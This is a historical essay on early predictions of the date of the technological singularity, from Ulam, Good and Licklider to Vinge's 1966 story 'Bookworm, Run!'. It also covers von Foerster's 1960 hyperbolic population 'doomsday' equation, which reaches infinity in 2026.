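# Early Predictions of the Date of the Technological Singularity, from the 1960s to the 1980s

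## What the early predictions were predictions of

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in the future after which an intelligence greater than human drives events, and people can no longer foresee them. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the phrase that meaning in the early 1980s, but people had been putting dates on similar ideas since 1959. By the late 1980s, a handful of scientists and writers had named years for the arrival of superhuman machines, or for the moment when some measure of human growth would become infinite. The vocabulary was still in use in June 2025, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that "We are past the event horizon". *Will AI kill us all* (2026) traces that image to Vinge's 1983 comparison with a black hole.

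The early predictions gave dates for different events, so listing the years side by side would be misleading. Someone who expected a computer to think like an ordinary adult by 1990 did not disagree with someone who expected a population equation to go to infinity in 2026.

### Acceleration, explosion and horizon

The earliest text that histories of the idea usually cite gives no date. It is *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a long memoir that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote after the death in 1957 of von Neumann, a founder of modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which gave the impression that history was nearing "some essential singularity" after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The memoir gives this one sentence, between a worry about the future standing of science and a remark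 on von Neumann's sense of humour. The sentence was already in the draft that Ulam sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer at the end of December 1957, which survives with their letters (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958). It is Ulam's paraphrase, leaves open which of the two men had the thought, and does not mention thinking machines.

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM lecture, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) argued that once a machine is good enough, people can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. The better-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), names the machine and defines it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than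 people can, those machines could do the same in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an intelligence explosion.

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is stricter than his argument requires. A machine that was excellent at engineering but poor at history could start the intelligence explosion without meeting the definition, so the explosion and the first ultraintelligent machine might arrive in different years. The speed of the explosion is also an open question. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that also needs AI to improve chip production, which is slowed by the wait for new factories.

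Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, credited Good with the essence of the runaway but emphasized its consequence, that the models people use to think about the future stop working once minds greater than ours drive progress. He distinguished this from the remark in Ulam's memoir, which seemed to him to concern "normal progress", whereas "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". In a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge repeated the distinction, saying that both ideas lead to an unknowable future but only his requires technology to make something smarter than a human being.

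Later writers have given the term more meanings. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine and found that most discussion concerns accelerating change, a prediction horizon, or an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) prefers Good's sense to Vinge's. He treats the intelligence explosion as the core meaning, unpredictable change as a looser one, and literal infinity as a very strict one.

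The choice among these views affects how forecasters can date the singularity. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that the strong forms of the views contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the first superhuman AI to 2099. This would conflict with Vinge's view that nobody can predict that far and with Good's view that progress after the AI will be faster than the old trend. Under either view, forecasters can at best use the trend to predict developments up to the arrival of that AI.

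### Four events

Human-level AI, meaning a machine that matches an ordinary adult across intellectual work, is the least demanding of the milestones people tried to date. Good's ultraintelligent machine is far more capable. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the cleverest human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. Good's machine must be better than AI+ but perhaps need not reach AI++. Chalmers allows decades for each step as a conservative figure, and reports that some people would say days for the last one. Deriving a date for ultraintelligence from a date for human-level AI therefore requires an assumption about how long the steps between them take, which early authors did not always state.

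Humans might also become superhumanly intelligent themselves. The starting point for this idea was *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby (1956). Ashby noted that a workman's muscles provide about a tenth of a horsepower, but with an engine he commands a thousand, and asked for devices that, "supplied with a little intelligence, will emit a lot". He treated intelligence as the power to select. For example, someone who decides which of two plumbers to ring makes a one-bit choice, which leads a secretary to make a 15.6-bit choice by finding the number among 50,000 in the directory.

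Ashby's amplifier was a separate machine that would solve problems for its owner. Vinge used "intelligence amplification" to mean raising a person's own abilities through networks, better interfaces or direct links to the brain. The same methods could work on animals, and Vinge suggested experiments on animal embryos. Vinge thought this approach was probably much easier than pure AI. Its arrival is harder to date because it has no obvious threshold. Vinge estimated in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get the top score on any written intelligence test.

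The remaining event is a mathematical one, in which a growth curve reaches infinity. Exponential growth can't do this by any given date, because the quantity rises by the same percentage every year and every doubling takes equally long. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises as the quantity gets bigger, so each doubling is quicker than the one before, and infinitely many doublings can fit into a few years.

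Chalmers quotes an example from Yudkowsky in which designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and computers then become the designers. After the first doubling, the designers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and the infinite series takes four years in total. The table compares this with ordinary exponential growth.

| Years elapsed | Exponential: every doubling takes two years | Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
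|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite |

The first two rows are not enough to tell which column they come from. Sandberg gives the general rule for a quantity X that grows at the rate g·X^φ, where g is a constant. If φ is 1, growth is exponential; if φ is greater than 1, X becomes infinite at a finite date. The hyperbolic column above has φ = 2 and g = ¼, so X becomes infinite in year 4. With the same g and starting value, lowering φ to 1.5 delays this to year 8. At 1.1 it happens in year 40, and at 1 it never happens. A date of this kind is therefore very sensitive to φ, which the forecaster has to estimate from noisy data.

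Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), defines the singularity as infinite progress in finite time, but Sandberg found few people, if any, who think infinite progress plausible. Sandberg quotes a more useful reading, that these infinities are idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". The physicist Heinz von Foerster's equation for world population runs to infinity in 2026, so it is sensible to infer that the equation must stop being true before then, but it implies nothing in particular about machines.

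Exponential growth has the opposite defect, since no date on the curve is special. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out that someone who knows machine intelligence grows exponentially still knows almost nothing about whether or when a singularity will come. To get a date, a forecaster has to choose a threshold separately, such as an estimate of what a human brain can do, and find the year when the curve crosses it.

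One forecast from 1960 was good as a prediction of amplified intelligence but poor as a prediction of AI. A study group on the US Air Force's future research problems had estimated that machines alone could not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider used this estimate in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He allowed about five years to develop a close working partnership between people and computers, and then fifteen years to use it before machines took over the thinking, though he added that "The 15 may be 10 or 500". The partnership was only a little late. In December 1968 the engineer Douglas Engelbart demonstrated a working system with windows and hypertext to an audience in San Francisco. Machines that could do much thinking on their own had not appeared by 1980.

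### What a date commits its author to

The Air Force estimate that "it would be 1980 before" machines could think is also ambiguous. It can mean that they would do so in 1980, or only that they would not do so sooner, and events never refuted the second reading. Old predictions often have this ambiguity. To handle it, the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, from the research group AI Impacts, records up to two dates for each statement: the earliest year by which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not, and the latest year at which it implies that AI is still less likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. A statement that human-level AI will not exist in 2050 gives only the second date, since the speaker may think 2065 is too early as well.

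A single-date prediction such as "about 2045" is quite bold, because it can be too early or too late. It also doesn't specify how large a miss would count as a failure. A range sets those limits, as when Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a prediction that could turn out wrong at either end. He chose calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. Such phrases are also hard to score, and Armstrong, in *AI timeline prediction data*, describes having to judge whether "within thirty years" or "during this century" gave a range or an end date.

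In 1965 Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. He was giving a probability by a deadline, with better than even odds by the end of 2000 and no particular year specified. A single miss cannot refute such a prediction, since a person who says 55 per cent expects to be wrong often. A miss still counts against the forecaster, more heavily the higher the stated probability, and a run of them would be damning.

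Other predicted dates depend on a condition. Chalmers predicts superintelligence "absent defeaters", meaning absent disasters, disinclination or active prevention. Early forecasters could similarly tie a date to money or effort, as in "ten years after somebody pays for it". Such a forecast is an estimate of how much work remains. If nobody pays, it cannot be proved wrong, so testing it fairly requires first checking whether the effort took place.

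The year in which a story is set is the weakest kind of commitment to a date, because the author can choose it to suit the plot. In a 1983 article excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge remarked, as advice about craft, that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep its world intelligible. A writer who puts a thinking machine in a given year claims only that readers will accept it, unless the writer separately says the year was meant as a forecast.

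Statistical studies tend to obscure these differences. *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, gave each of 95 timeline predictions a single "median AI" date. This makes it possible to average the predictions, but it treats a cautious bound the same as a confident guess.

### When a date is an extrapolation

How an author arrived at a date is separate from how the author phrased it and who the author was. An expert who relies on intuition, even good intuition, is still guessing. The data behind Armstrong and Sotala's study had a column for the method, with entries such as "outside view", "causal model", "noncausal model" and "expert authority". According to AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Armstrong and Sotala seem to have mistaken this column for a record of which predictors were experts.

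To count as an extrapolation, a predicted date needs a quantity that people have recorded over time and a stated rule for projecting it forward, so that another person with the same figures would get the same year. Without these, the date is a guess. It also needs a reason to think that the measured quantity will produce the predicted event. Without that reason, the author has extrapolated the quantity but not the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

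Intelligence is a poor quantity to base a forecast on. Toby Walsh notes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that whether its growth is "exponential" depends entirely on the scale, because the same progress measured in logarithms is a straight line. Forecasters have therefore used substitutes. Those in Amnon Eden's survey of accounts of acceleration, in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), include computations per second for a fixed sum of money, economic output and the density of energy flows. All of these can be measured, but linking them to a mind is difficult.

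The threshold is uncertain even for computer hardware, the most favourable case. Vinge describes an August 1992 workshop where a minority put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power, while another minority thought the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the first gap closes in about 20 years and the second in about 66. The two dates differ only because the estimates of the brain's computing power differ, and nobody had measured it.

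Matching the brain's raw capacity does not create a mind. Chalmers judged in 2010 that software was the bigger bottleneck and that hardware trends were therefore a bad guide to dates. Vinge relied on those trends, but he conceded much of this in 1993. He wrote that developing the software would probably take many false starts, so self-aware machines would come only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. On that view, the year when hardware matches the brain is the earliest date for such machines, and the forecaster still has to guess how long the programming will take.

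## Vinge's 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" and the year 1984

The earliest year connected with Vinge's name is 1984, which comes from the setting of a short story rather than from a hardware trend. The story, "Bookworm, Run!", is about a chimpanzee who does part of his thinking in a computer, and the American magazine *Analog* published it in March 1966. In his notes to *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), Vinge traced the story to 1962, when he was a senior in high school and wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. He thought he might be the first person to write about such a thing, but he was narrowly wrong. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) named Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die", from the March 1962 issue of the magazine *If*, as the earliest story he knew about amplifying intelligence in this way.

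Vinge first included the chimpanzee as a background detail, because he assumed that experimenters would try an intelligence amplifier on apes before they tried it on his human hero. When he told his younger sister the plot, she said that it sounded pretty dull apart from the chimpanzee. He agreed. The chimpanzee's story had an obvious ending, and he could write the "important" one about the human after the first had made him famous. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, also liked the chimpanzee and eventually bought the story. It was the first story Vinge wrote that sold, but SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* gives his debut as "Apartness", in *New Worlds* for June 1965.

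### Norman's link and how it fails

The chimpanzee, Norman Simmons, lives in the Labyrinth, a maze of secret tunnels that fills four cubic miles of rock under two towns in northern Michigan. Part of his mind is an ordinary ape's brain, and the rest runs on an optical computer, a faceted block of glass in another tunnel. The Army's Signal Corps supplied the implants in his head and a secret transmission method that can send several billion bits a second through solid rock, though no faster than light. William Dunbar, the mathematician on the project, explains that his team wanted brain and computer to cooperate as closely as the parts of one human brain. They therefore had to program the computer to work as a chimpanzee's mind does and to correct for the delay between brain and computer. The project is meant to find out whether the same method could give people an encyclopedic grasp of facts.

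Programming Norman's computer was so large a job that the team used Files Central, the archive of everything the United States government knows, and afterwards nobody cut the copper cable between the two machines. Norman, who prefers reading science fiction to studying history, finds that he can remember things he never learned, and his marks rise to straight A's. Within six weeks he has copied the whole archive into himself. He learns from it that unauthorised use of top-secret material carries the death penalty, so he erases the location of his own computer from the archive and runs away with his favourite books, a typewriter and a spare pair of Bermuda shorts.

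Dunbar compares the link to an enormous eidetic memory, one that retains everything exactly. If Norman sees a car and wonders about its make, he "remembers" the answer within a tenth of a second. If he wonders what a differential equation is, the answer means nothing to him until he works through the mathematics that comes before it, like any schoolchild. But Dunbar expects him to get from algebra well into calculus in a couple of hours, because he can pick the best explanation out of every textbook at once.

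Norman's main difficulty is choosing among his memories. Early in the escape he needs a password, but he calls up a technical report on the mathematics of passwords by mistake and screams as the cross-references pour in. Ashby had treated intelligence as the power to select, and on that view a larger memory doesn't help Norman until he learns to select from it. By the afternoon he has learned enough to suspect, from scattered facts, that the Soviet Union is less crippled than it seems and that the one known Soviet spy in the district may not be as lazy and incompetent as he appears. The spy really is a fool, but at his apartment Norman finds a far more capable agent whom American intelligence had missed.

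He gets as far as the waterfront at Marquette, a city on Lake Superior. Once he is about fifteen miles from his computer, signals take too long to travel between them, and the two halves of his mind fall out of sync. His thoughts break up into missile coordinates, scraps of adventure fiction and finally a string of binary digits, and the soldiers catch him.

General Pederson, who commands the Labyrinth, now wants to ensure that nobody ever uses the technique on a human being. He argues that people cannot outthink something that is by definition more intelligent than they are, and that a slight instability in the first person treated could mean "the death or domestication of the entire human race". Then an aide calls to report that the Soviet Union has wired a dog into a computer, and that one of its leaders intends to use the method on himself when it works. Pederson decides that he has to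 get there first. He reflects that no invention can really be suppressed, and that this one differs from the rest because it "meant an increased capability for invention". This idea is close to Good's intelligence explosion, except that the designers are amplified people instead of machines.

### Where the year comes from

Vinge gives the year in his headnote to the story in the 2001 collection: "It's 1984 (as seen by a teenager from the early 1960s)". The story itself never names its year, but it mentions enough other dates for a reader to work one out. Norman looks at a transport vehicle with a development contract from 1979 and first deliveries in January 1982. He also remembers flying instructions for a 1980 aircraft and bread riots in Pittsburgh "back in '81".

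References to a fusion generator invented by a man called Bender narrow the date further. The designers of the 1979 vehicle had planned to give it a rotary petrol engine, so presumably the generator did not exist yet. Soon after 1980, however, government regulations required builders to use plastics to keep the ruined coal and oil companies in business. Pederson first heard of the generator four years before the story takes place, and a customer in a bar says it was invented three years ago. The action must therefore fall between about 1983 and 1985, which agrees with the headnote.

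If 1984 was a prediction, Vinge made it 22 years ahead, counting from the first draft, or 18 years ahead, counting from publication. But the event it dates is the enhancement of a chimpanzee. Vinge's 2005 summary describes Norman as "a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence", and Dunbar gives him the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old. Norman's memory is superhuman, but he is childlike in most other ways. Pederson emphasizes that he escapes from the most secure place in America and finds a spy ring in under six hours, which could suggest that he already outperforms people. However, his plan for dealing with the spies comes from adventure stories and fails as soon as he tries it, and he never works out that distance is dangerous to him, although he has all the facts he needs.

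The Singularity in Vinge's sense has therefore not begun by the end of the story, though it is on its way. Pederson expects the world to be "unimaginably different" soon, but Vinge gave no year for the first amplified human, either in the story or in the 2001 notes. Readers can infer from "Bookworm, Run!" only that greater-than-human intelligence arrives some time after 1984, which is almost impossible to prove wrong because it sets no latest date.

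### Whether Vinge extrapolated

In his afterword, Vinge describes the story as an attempt at "a straightforward extrapolation of technology". He can only have meant this loosely. According to the headnote, he thought at the time that memory was just the retrieval of information, and he saw no reason why hardware shouldn't add to human reason as well. This is an argument that amplification is possible, but it contains no measured quantity or rate of change, so no year follows from it. Vinge also says that he had no technical knowledge of computers in 1962, and that this was perhaps lucky, because otherwise he might have become discouraged and written about punch cards.

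The rest of the setting supports this reading, because anyone who counts the brain link as a forecast for 1984 should also count cheap fusion and the infantrymen who fly over Marquette on jet packs. Bender's fusion generators run at room temperature on water vapour from the air, and by the end of the story anyone can buy one for twenty-five dollars. Vinge took the idea from "Damned If You Don't", a Randall Garrett story he admired, and used it to keep the background interesting where the plot sagged.

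One figure in the story can be compared with the real world. Pederson says that Files Central used to supply about 10^10 bits a day, that the daily reading then climbed past 10^12 and on to 10^14, and that Norman has taken almost 10^15 bits in total, the archive's entire contents. That is about 125 terabytes. In the story, the Library of Congress fills barely ten per cent of the archive's capacity, or about 12 terabytes if the archive is nearly full.

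Vinge was a teenager without technical knowledge, but his figures are consistent. At 10^14 bits a day, Norman would need ten days to copy everything, which fits within the six weeks. That rate is about 1.2 billion bits a second, which agrees with Dunbar's statement elsewhere that the link to Norman's brain has to carry more than a billion.

Vinge's figure for the size of the library was also reasonable for its time. In a lecture in December 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that all the world's books came to 24 million volumes and 10^15 bits. The Library of Congress had nine million of those volumes, or nearly 4 × 10^14 bits, about four times Vinge's figure. Later writers often used 10 terabytes for the Library, which is closer to Vinge. Taylor (2012), a member of the Library's technical staff, rejected that number in a post titled *The Immeasurable Library of Congress*. Taylor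 argued that a digital copy never captures every aspect of an original, so the amount of data in the Library depends on what one decides to keep. Vinge's figure is about right for the words in the books but far too small to include the maps, recordings and films.

The figure was much too high as a forecast of what a government could store in 1984. The table compares the archive with some real stores of data.

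| Store | Size | Number needed to hold Norman's archive |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 3380 disk unit, early 1980s | 2.52 gigabytes | about 50,000 |
| Web pages found by the AltaVista search engine, April 1996 | 170 gigabytes | about 735 |
| Mead Data Central, a commercial online service, 1996 | 2.4 terabytes | about 52 |
| Largest solid-state drive announced by the manufacturer Solidigm in November 2024 | 122.88 terabytes | about 1 |

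Both 1996 figures come from Lesk's *Mad Library Disease* (1996), which equates Mead's holdings with a library of over a million books. Twelve years after the story's date, one of the large online services had about a fiftieth of what Norman carried in his head. Lesk also found that the web was doubling in size every five months. At that pace it would have overtaken Norman's archive in about four years, around 2000. Today the archive would fit on a single drive of 9.8 × 10^14 bits, close to Pederson's "almost ten to the fifteenth". The kind of archive Vinge imagined did arrive, at least fifteen years late, but building it did not reveal how to connect one to a brain.

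The fifteen-mile limit on Norman's link is also hard to justify by calculation. A signal at the speed of light travels fifteen miles and back in 0.16 milliseconds. A single nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, and signals need several milliseconds to cross a human brain. Dunbar says that the coordination between Norman and his computer is as subtle as that between nerve paths in a human brain. By that standard, Norman could have travelled hundreds of miles and reached Canada with his mind intact before the delay became a problem, but Vinge needed him to be caught in Marquette.

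A proper extrapolation would have needed something to measure, and the obvious candidate is the number of nerve cells that experimenters can record from at once. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected this number from five decades of experiments and found that it had doubled about every seven years. Nobody had drawn that curve in 1962, but starting from one cell in 1960, it gives about ten cells in 1984. Dunbar's billion bits a second would require about ten million cells, even if each yielded a generous hundred bits a second, and the curve does not reach ten million until the 2120s or 2130s. The hundred bits is only a round number, but changing it tenfold moves the date by about 25 years, so no plausible figure brings it near 1984.

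### What informed people expected

Vinge later thought he had been less original than he once believed. In the 2001 afterword he calls his outlook in the 1960s "simply a product of ideas" that people such as Licklider, Ashby and Good had put forward. This is true of amplified intelligence in general, but much less true of the idea of putting wires in the head.

Licklider's 1960 timetable had people and computers in close partnership by about 1965 and machines thinking alone no earlier than 1980, so 1984 looks fairly ordinary as a date for machine-assisted minds. However, Licklider had in mind a person working at a desk. He had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking for information, converting figures into comparable units and plotting graphs. A computer could take over this work through a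 screen and a keyboard, without surgery.

The teenage Vinge was bolder than Licklider about storage. Licklider warned that keeping any appreciable part of the technical literature in a computer's memory meant "billions of bits and, unless things change markedly, billions of dollars". He concluded that it would not happen and that books would remain important. The archive in Vinge's story had almost a million billion bits. Vinge was right in the end, but a reader in 1966 had good reason to side with Licklider, who knew what memory cost.

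Engelbart published his plan for the same kind of partnership in October 1962, the year Vinge drafted his story. The stated goal of his report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, was to make people better able to approach, understand and solve complex problems. Engelbart discussed Ashby's idea of amplifying intelligence and accepted the phrase as a fair description of the work. He thought a person's effective intelligence already belonged to a system that included the person, language, tools, methods and training, so improving any of these would raise it. He imagined an architect designing a building at a display screen while the computer works out the consequences of each change.

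This way of thinking makes amplification gradual. Writing was an amplifier, and so was the pencil. Engelbart showed how much the pencil helps by tying one to a brick and asking people to write with it. If amplification is gradual, there is no first amplified human whose arrival could be dated. Vinge's link, however, requires an operation, which can be dated to a particular year.

Researchers were already putting electrodes into brains. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a current into particular parts of their own brains. In 1963 José Delgado, a physiologist at Yale, stood in a Spanish bullring and stopped a charging bull with a radio signal to an electrode in its head. The current in these experiments pushed the animal towards or away from some behaviour but did not teach it anything.

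Delgado's group later did link a chimpanzee, named Paddy, to a computer by radio, in work published in 1970. The computer detected a particular electrical pattern in her amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, and triggered an unpleasant stimulus elsewhere in her brain whenever the pattern appeared. Within six days the pattern had nearly disappeared, and Paddy had become quieter and less attentive. So by the end of the 1960s a computer could alter a chimpanzee's mind through a two-way link, although it made Paddy duller.

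Forecasters took the possibility of a direct link between brain and computer seriously enough that in the mid-1960s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked a panel of experts when one would come. But the people building tools for thought expected to amplify intelligence with devices outside the brain. Vinge's date was consistent with their hopes, though his method owed more to science fiction.

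### Brain–computer links in 2026

Implants that connect human brains to computers now exist as medical devices. In January 2024 surgeons placed the first implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, in a man paralysed below the shoulders by a diving accident. It has 1,024 electrodes and lets him move a cursor by intending to move his hand. In January 2026 the company reported that 21 people had enrolled in its trials. Other groups work on speech. At the University of California, Davis, a man with the paralysing disease ALS has been able to talk through a computer since 2023 by trying to speak. The system uses 256 electrodes in his brain and gets about 97 per cent of his words right.

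How far this is from Norman's link depends on what one counts. Neuralink's electrodes generate about 200 million bits of raw recording a second, a fifth of Dunbar's billion. The implant can send only about one million of these out of the skull each second, and nearly all of that is detail the user never intended to communicate. In 2024 the first patient reached about eight bits a second, measured by the choices he could make with the cursor. The implant therefore falls short of a billion bits a second by a factor of about a thousand in the data it transmits, and about a hundred million in what the user communicates.

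Sending information into the brain is harder, and Norman's abilities depend on it. The closest work concerns memory. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues at Wake Forest in North Carolina reported on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories. The team recorded the activity that went with successful remembering and then stimulated the patients with similar patterns. Their scores on memory tests rose by about 35 per cent. The technique may eventually help people with memory loss, but it improved patients' recall of things they had just seen, whereas the archive gives Norman facts he has never encountered.

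Animals have also received brain implants before people, as Vinge assumed they would. In 2021 Neuralink showed a macaque named Pager playing the video game Pong through the company's implants, which did not make Pager more intelligent. Meanwhile, rapid access to the contents of a great library has become common through screens and keyboards, as Licklider and Engelbart intended.

### The reviewers and Campbell's letter

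The story had a modest reception. Author Wars' *Bookworm, Run!*, an online bibliography, lists reprints in 1968, 1987 and 1994, the first in *Analog 6*, an anthology of stories from the magazine. The critic Algis Budrys reviewed the anthology for the rival magazine *Galaxy*. According to Rich Horton's account in Black Gate's *Galaxy, October 1968*, Budrys praised several of the other stories but was not very impressed with Vinge's.

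Later readers have been kinder, partly because they know what Vinge wrote next. Mark Olson, who surveyed Vinge's career for the New England Science Fiction Association, calls "Bookworm, Run!" "a fine story" and Vinge's first approach to the Singularity. Olson thinks the point of the plot is that if the technology makes a chimpanzee a match for the best that the United States can offer, it will change human beings beyond recognition. Neither Olson's review nor Horton's summary of Budrys mentions 1984, as one would expect if readers took the year as part of the setting.

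Vinge never wrote the sequel about the first amplified human, but he did attempt a similar story. The best-known response came from Campbell, who rejected that story in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Retellings tend to describe this as a rejection of the sequel itself. James Wallace Harris (2025), on the blog Classics of Science Fiction, repeats that version from an overview of superhuman intelligence in fiction by the writer Ted Chiang.

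Campbell's objection was about depiction. An author has to decide what a character notices, wants and does, but cannot work this out for a character far more intelligent than the author, because anyone who could would be just as intelligent. The web essay *YouCannotWriteThatStory* reads the letter similarly, as a claim that nobody can describe superhuman mental processes in terms that humans understand. Vinge concluded from the letter that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or portray them as children or in disguise. He later added senility to these options. Norman fits the advice. He has a vast memory but the judgement of a boy who has read too many adventure stories, and Vinge could easily imagine such a boy.

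Harris thinks the objection is silly. Campbell had published stories about space travel and atomic bombs long before either existed, as well as A. E. van Vogt's *Slan*, a novel about a superhuman race. Harris adds that a writer can start from abilities some people already have, such as exact memory or unusual colour vision, and ask what someone with stronger versions of them would do. In Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, an operation turns a janitor with a learning disability into a genius, and readers find him quite believable.

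These examples answer a weaker claim than Campbell's. An author in 1940 could work out from known physics what a rocket would do, without needing the rocket's abilities. The hero of *Slan* is nine when the book opens, which is one of the exceptions Vinge allows, and Harris himself describes Keyes's hero as reaching, not exceeding, the maximum of existing human abilities. Harris does have a point about small steps. An author can also spend a month inventing a move that the character makes in a second, and so can write a mind that is merely faster or better informed than ours. The difficulty grows as the character's mind gets further from ours, and Campbell's "neither can anyone else" is convincing only for a mind far beyond the human range.

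In the words that Vinge quotes, Campbell does not object to the timing of such a mind's appearance. He had bought a story in which human amplification was about to begin, and the rejected story would have had the same problem if Vinge had set it a thousand years later.

Vinge came to see the problem as affecting forecasters as well as novelists, and in the 2001 afterword he connects it with the Singularity. He suggests that Mark Twain could have predicted television but that no dog could have. Forecasters can still try to predict when the first superhuman mind will arrive, but Vinge had not yet done so in 1966.

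## Dates from growth curves that run to infinity

Vinge did not base his date of 1984 on a measured trend. Six years before his story appeared, three researchers in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois had derived a date from one. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted an equation to two thousand years of world population estimates and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The work is hard to fault as an extrapolation, but it predicts infinite crowding and does not involve machines.

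### People who talk to one another

Von Foerster had been studying how populations of cells multiply. The National Institutes of Health partly funded the new paper, which starts from the simplest case, in which individuals reproduce and die at fixed rates. The authors called the difference between the two rates the "productivity" of the individual, *a*. If *a* is constant, the population *N* grows exponentially.

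Biologists usually let a fall as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and space. This produces the logistic curve, an S shape that flattens out at a ceiling, and it describes fruit flies in milk bottles fairly well. The authors accepted the curve for flies, but they argued that human beings are different because they communicate. Without communication, creatures play a game against each other in which one's gain is more or less another's loss. Creatures that can communicate will form coalitions, until the whole population plays as one against nature. The authors reasoned that a should rise with N, because a larger coalition is more versatile and makes life safer and more comfortable.

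They wrote this as a = a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants for the data to settle. Since the population grows by aN a year, the growth equation becomes

dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k).

To solve it, divide both sides by N^(1+1/k) and integrate. The left-hand side gives −kN^(−1/k), so N^(−1/k) falls in a straight line as time passes and must reach zero at some date t₀. When N^(−1/k) is zero, N is infinite. Turned the right way up, the solution is

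N = K/(t₀ − t)^k,

where K is (k/a₀)^k. The authors named t₀ "doomsday" and the years remaining until it, t₀ − t, "dooms-time".

The doubling time follows directly. For N to double, (t₀ − t)^k has to halve, and if k is close to 1 this happens when half of the remaining time has gone. A population with 200 years left doubles in the next 100 years, then in 50, then in 25. The doubling time is always a fixed share of the time left, so both run out together. (The paper prints that share as 0.445. Its own equation, with its own value of k, gives 0.503.)

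### Twenty-four estimates

For data, the authors searched the literature and collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to 1958. They threw out figures that seemed to be copied from one another, so as not to count the same guess twice, and fitted all three constants by least squares:

- t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.50 years
- K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, give or take 0.14 × 10¹¹
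- k = 0.990, give or take 0.009

The root-mean-square deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7 per cent. The paper introduced the growth rate a as a "weak function" of the population N, but the fitted k makes a almost exactly proportional to N, so doubling the population roughly doubles the growth rate. In Sandberg's rule, where X grows at g·X^φ, this corresponds to a φ of 2.01.

The error of five and a half years gives a range from the middle of 2021 to the middle of 2032. It assumes the equation is right and measures only how precisely the data determine the constants. The early data are also weak. With these constants, the equation gives about 95 million people for the year 1, but most current estimates are at least twice that.

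### A warning with a joke in it

The paper's full title, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", names the day. The decimal .87 falls in the middle of November, and *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* calls the title a "public-relations masterpiece". The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains the day as a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The second decimal may have come out that way by chance or been adjusted to fit, but the error of about two thousand days in each direction is too large for it to matter.

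The authors calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to date doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Running the curve backwards, they found that a solitary "Adam" must have lived about 200 billion years ago, several times the age of the universe by any estimate of the time. They did not see this as a problem, because the assumption that people communicate loses its meaning that far back.

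Despite its jokes, the paper made a serious argument about birth control. Optimists held that technology would always feed the extra people, while pessimists expected famine. The authors agreed with the optimists about the past, since the population had kept to the curve through several technological revolutions, but they concluded that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but be "squeezed to death". They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for keeping the population constant. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family, and they mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one way to do it.

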